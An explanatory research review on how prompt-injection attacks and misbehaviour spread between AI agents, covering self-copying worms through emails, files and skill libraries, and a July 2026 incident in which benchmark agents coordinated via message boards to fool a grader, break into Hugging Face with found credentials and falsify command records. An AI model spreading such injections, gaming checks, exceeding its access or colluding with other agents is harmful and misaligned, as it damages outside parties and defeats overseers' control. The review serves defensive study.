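In 2024, Cohen, Bitton and Nassi built Morris II, named after a 1988 internet worm, to show that text could spread between AI assistants much as a computer worm copies itself from machine to machine. As *Share-Borne AI Virus* describes it, the attack targeted email assistants that automatically store incoming messages and look them up when drafting new ones. An assistant that retrieved an infected email could copy the attack into its own outgoing mail, which other assistants would then store. Later that year, Lee and Tiwari's *Prompt Infection* demonstrated self-copying text that passed directly between the agents of a single system.

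These attacks differ in how much the agent has to cooperate. Papadopoulos and colleagues point out that when software stores and retrieves incoming text word for word, it copies the attack without anyone having to persuade the agent. An attack that travels in ordinary messages depends on each new agent being persuaded to repeat it, and any agent may refuse or forget.

### A million agents in about 30 rounds

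In *Agent Smith*, Gu, Zheng and colleagues (2024) modeled a self-copying attack mathematically and tested it on up to a million simulated agents. Each agent was a copy of LLaVA-1.5, a small model that takes images and text as input, and kept an album of images from recent conversations. In every round, a program divided the agents into random pairs. One agent in each pair chose an image from its album and asked a question about it, and the other answered and saved the image. The team altered an image so that agents holding it would tend to choose it and produce harmful text.

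Let p be the share of agents that are infected. In a share p(1 − p) of the pairs, the questioner is infected and its partner is not, and the partner then catches the infection with probability b. There is one pair for every two agents, so new infections add ½bp(1 − p) to the infected share in each round. If each infected agent recovers with probability g, recovery removes gp. The infected share therefore changes by

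½bp(1 − p) − gp

When p is small, this is close to (b/2 − g)p, so the infection grows only if b is greater than 2g. An infected agent asks the questions in half of the rounds and stays infected for 1/g rounds on average, so R = b/(2g). The growth stops when the two terms are equal, at p = 1 − 2g/b, which equals 1 − 1/R, as in the earlier SIS model. With b = 0.8 and g = 0.1, for example, R is 4 and the infected share settles at 75%.

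While infected agents are rare, their number grows by about the same factor in every round. Going from one infected agent to a thousand takes as long as going from a thousand to a million. The time needed to infect a given share of N agents is therefore

ln N / (b/2 − g)

plus a number of rounds that does not depend on N. If every exposure infects and nobody recovers, a population a thousand times larger needs only 14 more rounds. The formula treats time as continuous, which makes growth slightly too fast. Counted in whole rounds, the number of infected agents can grow by at most half per round on average, so a thousandfold increase takes about 17.

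In the simulation with a million agents, nearly all became infected within 27–31 rounds. However, that run began with the image in 1,024 albums. Starting from a single agent would have taken about 17 rounds longer, even if every exposure had caused an infection. Gu and colleagues also ran simulations that started from a single agent, in populations of 256 and 1,024, and the attack still spread through the population.

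### What the simulation assumed

Random pairing makes the population well mixed, with no hubs and no separate groups to slow the attack. Every agent also talks and shares an image in every round, so each infected agent steadily meets new contacts, whatever the size of the population.

In the standard set-up, each agent's album holds ten images, and an infected agent recovers only after ten newer images have pushed out the harmful one. Agents receive an image in about half of the rounds, so an infection lasts about 20 rounds, during which the agent asks about ten questions. If it shares the harmful image each time, R is roughly 10b, where b is the chance that an exposure succeeds, so the attack can grow if b is just over 10%.

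An album of two images would reduce R to about 2b. Gu and colleagues tested albums of this size with 256 agents. After 16 rounds, 44–56% of the agents were producing the harmful text, compared with 78–90% when albums held ten images. With two-image albums, the infected share still passed 90% by about round 24.

A constant recovery rate can't explain that. If infections last four rounds on average, g is 0.25 and the infected share should settle at 50% at most. In the simulation, once the image was common, agents kept receiving new copies before the old ones dropped out of their albums, so recovery became rarer as the attack spread. The initial R determines whether such an attack can grow, but the attack may spread much further than we would predict from it.

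In some runs with a less heavily altered image, the image kept moving from album to album while fewer agents produced the exact harmful text. An operator who counted only harmful outputs might have concluded that the attack was dying out. The written attacks the team tried for comparison infected no agents.

### Files passed between personal assistants

*Share-Borne AI Virus* studied assistants that never talk to each other. Alice asks her assistant to summarise a report that contains a planted instruction, and the assistant saves the instruction in its private memory. Days later, it writes a handover note for Alice and includes the instruction. Alice shares the file with Bob, whose assistant reads it and saves the instruction in its own private memory.

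In the main experiments, the attacker also ran a server. Infected assistants sent their new files to the server, which returned the files with a fresh copy of the attack. The assistants still had to remember the instruction and act on it during a later, unrelated task. Between 96% and 100% of infected assistants uploaded at least one file.

The team first ran four models in 36 simulated workflows, each with 3–12 assistants and one infected file. It then ran each model in three larger workflows with 30 assistants and three infected files. It attributed each infection to the last file the assistant had read before becoming infected that either came from an infected assistant or was one of the original infected files.

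| Model | Readers infected by an infected file | Assistants infected, small groups | R, infected in steps 0–15 | R, infected in steps 16–30 | Assistants infected, groups of 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 69% | 38% | 1.32 | 0.94 | 60–80% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 76% | 47% | 2.12 | 0.41 | 77–97% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 94% | 85% | 1.57 | 0.57 | 90–100% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 100% | 98% | 1.59 | 0.68 | 90–100% |

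All four models were above the outbreak threshold early on. The average number of others that each infected assistant infected had to fall later, because each group had only 30 assistants. Across the 12 large runs, 32 of the assistants that started with an infected file became infected, and so did 286 others. At most one assistant infected each of those 286, so the 318 infected assistants infected at most 0.90 others each on average. Assistants infected late also had less time to infect others before the run ended.

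Most assistants that read an infected file adopted the instruction, but they rarely came across one, which limited the spread. In the small groups, an uninfected assistant had an 18% to 55% chance of encountering an infected file each time it read something, depending on the model. When writing files, GPT-5.6 Luna and Kimi-K2.6 included the instruction about half as often as the other two models did.

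### How much of R came from the design?

The team built the 30-assistant networks so that outbreaks would neither die out early nor take over too easily. Between 65% and 80% of the assistants were within three hops of a seed, and at least two independent paths led to every assistant. An R above 1 under these conditions shows that the models will pass the attack on when the workflow allows it, but it is weak evidence of how often real offices provide such opportunities.

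GPT-5.6 Luna appeared to be below the outbreak threshold in the small groups but above it in the larger ones, where its early R was 1.32. In the small groups, its chains of infection had about a 71% chance of continuing at each hop, so half of them ended within two hops, often with plenty of time left. Above the threshold, chains that die out mostly do so early, but Luna's kept ending at later hops too. The two settings differed in too many ways to say which difference mattered most.

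Infected assistants almost never recovered, and nearly all of them still had the stored instruction after 15 time steps, the longest interval the team checked. An infected assistant could therefore keep infecting others as long as it wrote files that uninfected assistants read. This means the measured values of R depend partly on how long the simulation ran, and regular memory resets would lower them.

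Files also let an outbreak pause and then resume. In one run with GPT-OSS-120B, the infections descending from one seed stopped for 23 time steps and then reached five more assistants. In a run with DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the first assistant to read an infected file ignored the instruction, but three others later read the same file and were infected. Those three and the assistants infected downstream of them made up 25 of the run's 28 infections. An operator who checked only the first reader's behavior would have missed the danger.

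### Superspreading differed by model

Superspreading differed greatly among the four models, which the previous figures combined. Epidemiologists measure how unevenly infections are spread with a dispersion parameter, which is small when a few individuals cause most infections. The fitted value was 0.37 for Kimi-K2.6, 0.62 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro and 1.18 for GPT-OSS-120B. Estimates for SARS and COVID-19 are roughly between 0.1 and 0.6. For GPT-5.6 Luna, the value was above 1,000, which means infections were no more uneven than expected by chance under a Poisson distribution, and no Luna assistant infected more than three others.

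One Kimi-K2.6 assistant infected 19 others. The early R for that model is based on only 25 assistants, and excluding this one would lower it from 2.12 to about 1.4. A model's R can therefore depend heavily on whether a run includes a file that all the assistants read.

Superspreading can also make a model with a higher R less likely to start a large outbreak. Taken at face value, Kimi's R and dispersion imply that about 32% of infected seeds would start a large outbreak in a large population. The figure for Luna is 44%, despite its much lower R, because its infections are spread more evenly. These estimates are rough because each R comes from 19–30 assistants and, as noted earlier, late infections exaggerate the unevenness.

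### Harmful goals and unaided copying

Many of the planted goals were harmless, such as a false claim about which soft drink the user prefers. When the team used only goals that would damage security or falsify records, the attack spread less far. The share of runs in which it reached a fourth hop fell from 24% to 8% for GPT-5.6 Luna and from 76% to 39% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. With DeepSeek, the attack still infected 91% of assistants, so restricting it to harmful goals did little to prevent infection for that model.

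Removing the attacker's server had a larger effect. The team tested this with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, another DeepSeek model, in small groups. The attack infected a first assistant in 38% of runs, reached a second hop in 30%, a third in 12% and a fourth in 5%. Most of the loss occurred because infected assistants left the attack out of the files they wrote. They omitted it from 32% of files at the first hop and from about 65% at the next two. The copies they did write were mostly accurate.

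It is unclear whether this unaided version was above the threshold. Its chains kept dying out from hop to hop, as expected if R were below 1. However, about half of the runs that got beyond the first hop ended because the groups were too small for further spread.

Attack strength also depended on how much effort went into the search for an attack. Finding one that spread among copies of GPT-OSS-120B took 109 trial runs and cost less than $2 in calls to that model. For GPT-5.6 Luna, it took 4,002 runs and about $200. The team stopped searching on Grok 4.6 after 571 runs, when the attack was reaching a second hop about 20% of the time, and did not try the strongest models available. A low transmission rate after a short search may therefore be due as much to the limited search as to the model's resistance.

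### Agents that have to be persuaded

Papadopoulos and colleagues measured transmission by messages in two settings. In the first, six coding agents worked on a shared project. One of them had the planted ideology in its system prompt and could only send direct messages. When it could message all the others, it often converted much of the team, depending on the ideology and the model. When it could message only one agent, which then had to pass the ideology on, adoption was low. Much of the spread in the fully connected team came directly from the first agent, so the result is closer to the effect of a persistent committed agent than to an epidemic with R above 1.

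The second setting, the *virus chain*, tested whether new hosts could keep the spread going. An infected agent exchanged messages with an uninfected one, and the software then wiped both contexts, leaving only what each agent had saved in its files. Newly infected agents then met the next group of uninfected agents. The team ran a fixed number of meetings at each hop because the number of infected agents would otherwise have grown too large to simulate.

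For attacks that called for an action, the first agent succeeded in 61% of meetings. The rate dropped slightly at the second hop, then stayed at about 50% along the chain because 88% of later agents carried the text in their system prompt, from which it spreads far more easily than from other files.

At an infection rate of 50% per meeting, the attack grows if each infected agent meets more than two uninfected ones. If agents could not edit their system prompts, and the rate were the 17% reported earlier for other files, the threshold would be about six. The experiment fixed the number of meetings in advance, so it measured the infection rate, q, but not whether real agents meet enough others for the attack to grow.

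When the text was in the system prompt, the attack failed mainly because the infected agent didn't pass it on (23% of meetings) or the other agent didn't adopt it (22%). Agents with a coding task were less likely to spread the attack, mostly because they focused on the task. Idle agents with little sense of their own role were the easiest to infect. Conditions in the chain were close to ideal for an attacker, since each agent started with little to do and was connected to an infected partner.

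The search methods that had produced successful attacks in the chain found none that kept spreading through posts in a simulated social network. Even when a post infected an agent, that agent's own posts did not infect others. Agents trusted strangers' posts less than direct messages, and unrelated posts diluted the attack. In a feed like this, q and the number of readers per post both fall, which lowers R.

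### Poisoned tools in a shared library

Some coding agents save the tools they write, called skills, in a library that agents search in later sessions. Wu, Shi and colleagues (2026) found in *EVOMAL* that malicious code could reproduce there because agents use existing skills as templates for new ones. The team placed eight malicious skills among 232 ordinary ones and gave agents 153 programming tasks. Agents wrote a new malicious skill in 20–42% of the tasks, depending on the model, and nearly all of the copied code ran.

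This rate is the exposure rate multiplied by the copying rate. At least one planted skill appeared in the agent's search results in 78% of tasks. DeepSeek-V4-Pro then copied the malicious pattern 53% of the time, and GPT-OSS-120B did so 26% of the time. The eight planted skills led to 31–64 new ones, or four to eight each. A copy continues the outbreak only if later sessions find it and copy it again, so four to eight copies per planted skill does not by itself mean that R is far above 1.

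Wu, Shi and colleagues tested this by removing the attacker's eight original skills after the first round of tasks. After each round, they replaced half of the remaining library with newly written skills. The infection still grew with Qwen3-Coder-Next, and by the fifth round agents were writing malicious skills in 68% of tasks. It also persisted in Gemma 4 and Devstral, at lower rates. It slowly declined in GPT-OSS-120B and collapsed immediately in MiniMax-M2.7 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

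DeepSeek-V4-Pro copied malicious skills more often than any other model, but its infection collapsed because it wrote skills for very specific purposes and later searches never returned them. Qwen3-Coder-Next wrote general-purpose skills, and infected ones kept appearing in about 65% of tasks. A test of how readily each model copies malicious code would have ranked DeepSeek as the most dangerous, even though its R was effectively zero after the removal.

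The team also varied how much of the library it replaced in each round. With DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the share of tasks producing malicious skills stayed near its starting level when the team replaced 25% of the library. The share levelled off at about 53% when half was replaced, and reached 60% and was still rising when three-quarters was replaced. The paper treats this as a critical threshold. But the 53% matches the result of the run in which the attacker's skills stayed in the library. Once those skills were gone, the infection collapsed at the same replacement rate. The test therefore seems to show how widely a permanent source can spread malicious skills, rather than the point where an outbreak can sustain itself.

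The set-up also encouraged copying. The team asked agents to write a reusable tool for every task and showed them existing skills as source code that they could read but not run directly. Agents that could call an existing tool would probably write fewer copies.

### A bias that fades

Some influences weaken as they pass from agent to agent. In *Thought Virus*, Weckbecker, Müller and colleagues (2026) studied subliminal prompting, which biases a model through text with no apparent connection to the bias. They told one copy of the small model Qwen2.5-7B to love a particular three-digit number, chosen because it made the model more likely to name a certain animal. That copy talked to a second, which talked to a third, and so on through six agents. The team discarded the few conversations that mentioned the animal, then asked each agent for its favourite animal.

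The next table shows how often agents named the lion, compared with agents in conversations about random numbers.

| Position in the chain | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th | 6th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Increase in "lion" answers | 20.2× | 6.3× | 5.0× | 3.3× | 2.0× | 2.1× |

The largest loss came at the first hop. By the sixth agent, the effect was statistically significant for only three of the ten animals tested. Sending replies back along the chain made no significant difference.

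The effect on honesty was much smaller. In chains of three agents, Weckbecker and colleagues compared numbers linked to true answers with numbers linked to common misconceptions. The difference in accuracy averaged 1.0 percentage point for the first agent, 0.6 for the second and 0.4 for the third.

R does not describe the spread of bias well, because it counts agents as either infected or not, while bias varies in degree. If an agent counts as infected only above a certain level of bias, the chain ends when the bias falls below that level, however many agents are further along. Several biased neighbours might reinforce each other's bias, but agents in a line have little opportunity to do so.

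### Evidence from outside these experiments

Self-copying attacks have also appeared during model training. OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (July 2026) introduced a model trained to find weaknesses in the company's other models before wide release. According to *Share-Borne AI Virus*, OpenAI reported in September that adversarial training of its models had produced injections that copied themselves into emails, files and Slack messages. OpenAI observed no effects outside simulated tools.

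Researchers counted 506 posts containing prompt injections within 72 hours on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. These posts were attempts, whether or not they succeeded. Papadopoulos and colleagues looked for signs that such attacks were spreading on Moltbook and found several attempts but no evidence of a very successful one.

The following table compares the experiments. The R for Agent Smith is the estimate derived above from the size of the album.

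| Study | Model | Agents and network | R or transmission rate | Did spread sustain itself? | What was artificial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gu and colleagues | LLaVA-1.5 | Up to a million, in random pairs | R up to about 10 | Yes | Every agent talked and shared an image in every round |
| *Share-Borne AI Virus*, with server | Four models | 30, sharing files | Early R of 1.3–2.1 | Yes, until few uninfected assistants remained | Networks designed to prevent early extinction |
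| *Share-Borne AI Virus*, without server | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Small groups, sharing files | 38% of runs infected a first assistant | Unclear | Too few assistants for long chains |
| Papadopoulos and colleagues, virus chain | Mainly Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash | Successive pairs | About 50% per meeting | The rate held steady, but R was not measured | Mostly idle agents, with a fixed number of meetings |
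| Wu, Shi and colleagues | Six models | Successive sessions with a shared library | New malicious skill in 20–42% of tasks | In three of six models | Agents had to write a tool for every task |
| Weckbecker and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B | Six in a line | Bias fell from 20.2 to 2.1 times the control level | No, it weakened along the chain | Each agent passed messages to only one new agent |

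## Can misbehaviour spread without an attacker?

In the attacks described so far, someone wrote a text that was meant to spread. In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's agents joined an attack on another company, though no outsider had instigated it. Much of what they did looks like contagion, but the agents also shared a model, a set of tasks and a reason to cheat, so some would probably have misbehaved without any contact with each other.

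### From a request for help to an attack

On July 7, OpenAI began testing its models' hacking skills on a benchmark called ExploitGym, using tens of thousands of agents. Each had to break into a test program through one specified flaw and retrieve a hidden piece of text, the flag, as proof. The agents were supposed to work alone, but they all installed software through the same internal package service. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, the agents unexpectedly began to communicate through it.

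The evaluation group METR investigated an incident with a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. On the evening of July 8, an agent that had decided its task was impossible left a request for help where other agents could see it. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. The agents soon worked out how to calculate their flags without breaking into anything, but they believed that a grader would read their transcripts and reject flags obtained this way. Hundreds of agents spent days looking for ways to fool this grader. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI ran no such check, so the agents could have passed by submitting the flags.

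This search led the agents to Hugging Face, where they hoped to find records that would show how the grader worked. On July 10, one agent found working login credentials on the public internet and shared them. Early the next morning, the same agent found a way to read private data from Hugging Face's servers. A second agent did the same and posted its results. Among the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, participation then rose from about 20% to more than 90%. The overall share was lower, about 700 of 1,200, presumably because many of the others had stopped running by then.

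Most of the agents in the attack stopped early on July 12, many of them at the same moment, and METR could not establish why. Hugging Face shut out the remaining agents on July 13.

The message board held about 1.2 million entries, but agents had split long files into hundreds or thousands of pieces. METR identified about 63,000 separate messages and 6,000 files, and estimated that a few thousand more were among the entries it could not classify.

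### What the agents shared and what they copied

The agents' behaviour has three possible explanations: they may have adopted it from the board, they may have reacted alike to a common cause, or several of them may have had the same idea independently. Each explanation fits a different part of the incident.

A common cause best explains why so many agents were inclined to cheat. About 95% of the agents in the attack were copies of a single unreleased research model, and 30–40% of the benchmark's target programs were impossible to break into as specified. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) adds that 93% of the tasks discussed on the board came from the hardest 22%. By these figures, a hard task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed as an easier one. The agents' mistaken belief about the grader also came from a common source, the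 benchmark's published paper, although agents then repeated it to each other.

The message boards look more like independent discovery. Agents used an earlier board in June. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), staff traced a June 27 alert from a monitoring tool to an improvised board but decided not to stop the evaluation. On July 6, OpenAI replaced the package service and erased the messages stored there. By July 8, agents had set up two new boards about five hours apart, and the agent that started the second did not know about the first.

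The replacement accidentally tested whether agents used message boards only because earlier agents' messages told them to. If so, erasing the messages should have ended the practice. It came back almost at once, so the agents probably started it on their own, unless they had read about it somewhere that OpenAI had not erased.

The agents may have learned to look for each other in training. Fortune's *OpenAI agents passed secret notes for months* (2026) reports that agents given impossible tasks during training in May had left notes for each other in files. If training reinforced this, later copies of the model would tend to look for other agents even with a clean context and an empty message board. The common cause would be in the model's weights, so wiping sessions or message boards would not remove it.

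Adoption is the best explanation for the attack itself. Hundreds of agents are unlikely to have picked the same company, found the same credentials and discovered the same method on the same morning by chance. METR also found agents that changed plans immediately after reading about the breakthrough. One abandoned its work on the grader, posted an alert and set up a place on the board to organise the attack.

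The transcripts can be used to distinguish copying from independent discovery, as a harmless example shows. On July 9, an agent created a personal mailbox on the board, but nobody used it. About five hours later, a different agent had trouble with the length of the main list and invented mailboxes again, apparently without having seen the first one. The idea then spread. In the earliest clear case of copying, an agent looked at a mailbox seven minutes after it was created, reasoned that the convention was useful and made its own. An observer who saw only the mailboxes could not have known which agents had copied the idea.

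### Why did they join?

METR had AI agents classify the reasons 100 agents gave for joining the attack. All 100 joined during the hour when the most new agents did, and each could have several reasons.

| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the grader, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions or other agents' transcripts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
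| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent, or a division of labour | 25 |
| Resetting the target program | 25 |
| Helping peers or the group | 21 |

Most of the agents seem to have joined because the attack looked useful, which is closer to simple contagion than to conformity. One convincing post could persuade any agent with the same problem, even if few others had joined. But some agents cited what their peers were doing. One recognised that the attack was outside its task, then added: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

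We cannot tell from the table how much seeing others join influenced an agent. An agent's stated reasons may not be its actual reasons, and agents that joined in the busiest hour had seen both the breakthrough and a growing number of participants, so the two influences are hard to separate. METR also relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to classify the reasons and did not check the classifications in detail. Copies of GPT-5.6 Sol had taken part in the attack.

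Misbehaviour also spreads differently when hundreds of agents read the same post than when it passes from one agent to the next. The earlier calculation for a shared board assumed that agents read random posts, and it gave a modest R. Here, agents all over the board noticed one breakthrough, so a few posts may have drawn in hundreds of agents while most participants recruited nobody. METR did not work out which post recruited which agent, so R can't be calculated from its figures.

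Orders from coordinating agents probably played a smaller part in recruitment. Only a quarter of the joiners in the table mentioned an assignment or a division of labour. One agent did send about 10% of all assignments on the board while it was active, and 9 of 30 randomly chosen agents had received work that traced back to it, but it was not a main organiser of the attack.

Some agents went further than borrowing a method and put the group's goal ahead of their own. When agents were running out of time, recruiters persuaded them to run experiments that could ruin their own tasks but would give the others information. One agent with a large budget left hesitated, then agreed after others urged it to make the sacrifice. It already believed that its chance of passing was close to zero, which made the request easier to accept. Wanting to pass the test does not explain this behaviour, since the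 experiment could only help other agents.

### The same board, different adoption rates

Nearly every agent that was there to see the attack joined it, but other behaviours on the same board spread much less. Agents developed a way to falsify the record of the commands they had run, and used it in at least 96 of the roughly 1,300 transcripts (7%). Trying it could crash the agent's own session, and many agents had stopped before the best version appeared, so reluctance is only part of the reason the figure is low.

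The way the trick was presented may also have mattered. At least three agents seem to have found a similar trick before the agent whose version spread. Neither of the two that kept running seems to have posted ready-to-use code and instructions, but the agent whose version spread did. METR cautions that its reconstructed times could be wrong, but the case suggests that q depends on how easily a reader can act on a message.

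Restraint could also spread. An agent with access to a stolen email account considered writing to the owner of a private dataset and asked the board for permission. Another agent objected that this would be social engineering (manipulating a person to gain access), and the first dropped the idea. Such objections were rare and narrow. METR describes one agent that refused to join the attack because the attack was malicious. METR found only three to six agents that considered alerting a human, and none did.

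The 90% participation rate is not an estimate of q for ordinary agents because, as Anderson points out, an agent was unlikely to find the board unless it was already exploring ways to cheat. About 1,200 of at least 20,000 agents used the board, or 6% at most, so they were a highly selected group. OpenAI had also turned off safeguards against hacking for the test. Agents with achievable tasks and normal safeguards might have ignored the same posts.

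### How to separate the explanations

The existing transcripts could show more about who influenced whom. METR traced 93 of 100 randomly chosen messages to the exact action that produced them, and could often identify the readers. Investigators could therefore find the last relevant post each agent read before joining the attack, much as *Share-Borne AI Virus* traced infections through files. An agent that started attacking before it had read any such post must have had another reason to attack.

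A repeat of the test in a sealed environment would give stronger evidence. Some agents would get possible tasks and others impossible ones, with and without a message board:

| Tasks | Without a board | With a board |
|---|---|---|
| Possible | How often agents attack with no special motive | What the board adds without a shared problem |
| Impossible | What the shared problem causes by itself | Closest to the conditions in July |

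If agents with impossible tasks attacked outsiders almost as often without a board as with one, a common cause would be enough to explain the incident. If they attacked only when they had a board, contact between them would be necessary.

The board supplied credentials and methods as well as encouragement, so isolated agents might be just as willing to attack but unable to. Another group should therefore receive the same credentials and methods in a file, with no sign that other agents are using them. Comparing that group with the agents that have a board would show how much other agents' example mattered. METR could not run any such test on the main model because OpenAI had deactivated it after the incident.

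### A public wiki and another company's agents

OpenAI's agents also used a public website as a message board. Wu and colleagues cite a reconstruction by the Nightingale Collective, which went through the edit history of the site, DSEWiki, and found about 18,000 posts by agents that identified themselves as OpenAI systems. The agents exchanged answers and ways to get around restrictions. OpenAI has acknowledged that its agents used a public wiki in this way.

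The number of posts is a poor measure of the number of infected agents, since one agent can post many times and readers may post nothing. It also doesn't explain how the agents all reached the same site. Wu and colleagues suggest a hidden channel inside OpenAI's systems, a clue in the tasks, independent discovery, or information already on the web. A record of what each agent read before its first visit would help decide between these explanations. If agents from separate runs arrived without having seen the address anywhere, independent discovery would be the most likely explanation.

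Another company's agents have behaved similarly. In the UK AI Security Institute's tests, copies of Anthropic's Mythos 5 shared code repositories and used GitHub accounts that other agents had created. A quirk of one OpenAI model therefore cannot explain every case. But the companies may train their agents in similar ways. According to Anderson, OpenAI believes that training agents to work under a coordinating agent made them more likely to defer to other agents, and Anthropic probably trains its agents similarly.

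### Inheriting a half-finished plan

The July incident involved a great many interacting agents but had no control group. Wu and colleagues' benchmark has controlled comparisons but does not include spreading between agents. Its 20 scenarios range from paying invoices and handling medical data to shutting down an AI model. In each, the agent has four tools: two for inspecting the situation, one for completing the task safely, and one that takes the prohibited action.

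The main comparison covers four models. The last column shows how much more often an agent did harm after inheriting a harmful plan than after being asked directly to do the same harm.

| Model | Normal task | Direct malicious request | Inherited history | Increase over direct request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0% | 90% | 95% | 5 points |
| deepseek-v4-flash | 5% | 40% | 85% | 45 points |
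| glm-5.3-flash-ioa | 0% | 10% | 40% | 30 points |
| glm-5.3-ioa | 0% | 20% | 55% | 35 points |

The highest rate, from the Qwen model, is the least informative because that model has weakened refusals, wrote the harmful histories, and already obeyed 90% of direct requests. In the other three models, the rate of harm after an inherited history ranges from 40% to 85%, which is 30 to 45 points higher than after a direct request. Across these three, the agent did harm only after inheriting the history in 23 cases and only after the direct request in one. This difference is hard to attribute to chance, even with a single run per case.

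Two more models gave similar results when the pending action appeared in the history as ordinary text instead of an unfinished tool call. A second version of the DeepSeek model went from 60% to 100%, and a model that an outside provider labelled GPT-5.5 went from 21% to 53%. So a model that resists a direct request may still carry out the same plan when it looks like work in progress.

A complete action seems to influence a model more than unfinished reasoning or text. Wu and colleagues cut the histories short at different points and gave them to one of the GLM models. The model did harm in 6 of the 22 cases where the history ended with a complete tool call, and in none of the 38 where the history broke off partway through reasoning or ordinary text. This resembles METR's finding about ready-to-use code, but neither result is conclusive, and the histories Wu and colleagues compared also differed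 in length and content.

The effect may arise because the agent assumes that someone has already authorised the plan, because it prefers to finish what has been started, or because accurate observations in the history make the harmful step seem better justified. The experiment cannot separate these explanations, because the agent inherited the malicious request, the observations, the reasoning and the pending action together. Wu and colleagues propose removing the observations, the reasoning and the action in every combination, and adding a new instruction not to proceed.

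The benchmark does not test the rest of the chain. The harmful histories were synthetic and came from one model, and each experiment had only one handoff. No agent had to write down the plan, find another agent and persuade it to join.

### Finding a channel

Wu and colleagues' audit of test software shows that small differences in configuration decide whether separate agents can reach each other. The same kind of transfer that worked between two containers on a default network failed in Harbor, which gives each project its own network. Another system, Inspect, turns off networking in the containers it sets up. In some web-browsing tests, agents have separate browsers but share accounts on a website, so one agent might see what another saved there. In the scoring software for a coding benchmark, one attempt could overwrite another's files.

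The audit did not test whether agents would find such channels by themselves, but the July incident is some evidence that they can. The agents in that incident noticed each other's activity in the package service and worked out for themselves how to leave messages. An operator therefore cannot assume that a channel is safe just because nobody has told the agents about it.

### Testing whether a model continues

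Wu and colleagues' benchmark is a *continuation evaluation*, which places a model in a context that already contains misaligned behaviour and records whether the model continues, corrects or ignores that behaviour. The UK AI Security Institute has built one for research sabotage. The model takes over a simulated research project in which earlier steps were already undermining the work. The evaluation measures whether the model continues the sabotage and whether its reasoning matches what it openly says and does. Preliminary results suggest frontier models sometimes continue the sabotage.

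Models in these tests can sometimes detect that another model wrote part of their supposed history. A model that detects this may behave better because it treats the situation as a test, or it may continue in the role it has been given. Either reaction would make the measured rate a poor estimate of the rate in real handoffs.

Evaluators can use the same method to measure how q varies across other channels, such as memory files, shared code, messages, web pages and the summaries that agents write when their context fills up. The strongest version would let the affected model write its own summary or message, give that to a fresh session, and repeat the process. This would show whether a harmful plan survives being rewritten by agents that nobody has told to pass it on.

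## Does mixing different models stop the spread?

In most of the experiments described so far, every agent ran the same model, so a text that infected one agent could usually infect others. An operator can instead mix model families, which are groups of models that share a developer and much of their training. Mixing lowers R if a text that infects one family tends to fail on the others. Indirect evidence from 2026 suggests that many texts infect more than one family.

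### Counting infections by family

Agents from different model families may differ in how easily they are infected and how readily they infect others. Brauer explains that epidemiologists then have to track infections in each group separately. They use a *next-generation matrix*, whose entry in row i and column j is the number of agents in family i that one infected agent in family j infects while few agents are infected. R is the largest eigenvalue of this matrix, which is the factor by which infections grow from one generation to the next once the mix of families among infected agents has settled. *Petri nets in epidemiology* credits the method to Diekmann and colleagues and to van den Driessche and Watmough, who elaborated it.

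Suppose a population has two families, A and B:

| | One infected A agent | One infected B agent |
|---|---|---|
| New infections in A | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| New infections in B | 0.3 | 0.6 |

An infected A agent infects an average of 0.8 other A agents and 0.3 B agents, or 1.1 in total. An infected B agent infects an average of 0.5 A agents and 0.6 other B agents, which is also 1.1. R is therefore 1.1, and one infected agent can start a large outbreak across both families. Without transmission between the families, every outbreak would die out, because 0.8 and 0.6 are both below 1.

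Now suppose a filter on messages from B to A cuts the 0.5 to 0.2. The eigenvalues solve

(0.8 − R)(0.6 − R) = 0.2 × 0.3

and the larger solution is about 0.96, so outbreaks die out. An infected A agent still infects 1.1 others, but an infected B agent now infects only 0.8, and about 45% of the infected agents are in B. An operator who measured only the A agents would wrongly conclude that the population was above the threshold.

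Connecting two separate populations raises R, and in this example it made an outbreak possible even though each family was safe alone. But an operator choosing models can lower R by replacing half of a uniform population with another family. If the families are equally common and agents contact each other at random, an A agent would meet twice as many A agents in a population of only A agents as in the mixed one, so R would be 1.6. In a population of only B agents, R would be 1.2. Both values are higher than the mixed population's 1.1.

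### How many families are enough?

Suppose a population contains m equally common families and agents contact each other at random. Let R₁ be the reproduction number if all the agents came from one family, and let c be the transmission probability across families as a fraction of the probability within a family. An infected agent has 1/m of its contacts in its own family, where it infects R₁/m agents. It infects c times as many in each of the other m − 1 families. Adding these up gives

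R = R₁(1 + (m − 1)c)/m

The formula gives the same R if the text was written for one family and the others resist it, whichever agent passes it on. For R₁ = 3, the results are:

| Families | R if c = 0 | R if c = 0.1 | R if c = 0.3 | R if c = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.5 | 1.65 | 1.95 | 2.55 |
| 4 | 0.75 | 0.98 | 1.43 | 2.33 |
| 10 | 0.3 | 0.57 | 1.11 | 2.19 |
| Very many | 0 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 2.1 |

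With four families, mixing keeps the population below the threshold only if c is less than about 0.11. Adding more families helps less and less, because R can never fall below cR₁. If c is above a third, no number of families is enough.

The families also have to actually differ. Suppose c is 0.1 but two of the four families share an underlying model, so a text written for one works equally well on the other. That text can infect half the population at the full rate, which raises R from 0.98 to 3 × (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 1.65.

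### The argument over software monoculture

Computer security experts had a similar debate about operating systems. *CyberInsecurity* (Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues, 2003) argued that Microsoft's dominance exposed most of the world's computers to the same attacks. Worms such as Nimda and Slammer spread quickly because nearly every target had the same flaws. Spare computers protect against random faults, but not against an attack that can reach all of them, so the report recommended using several kinds of system.

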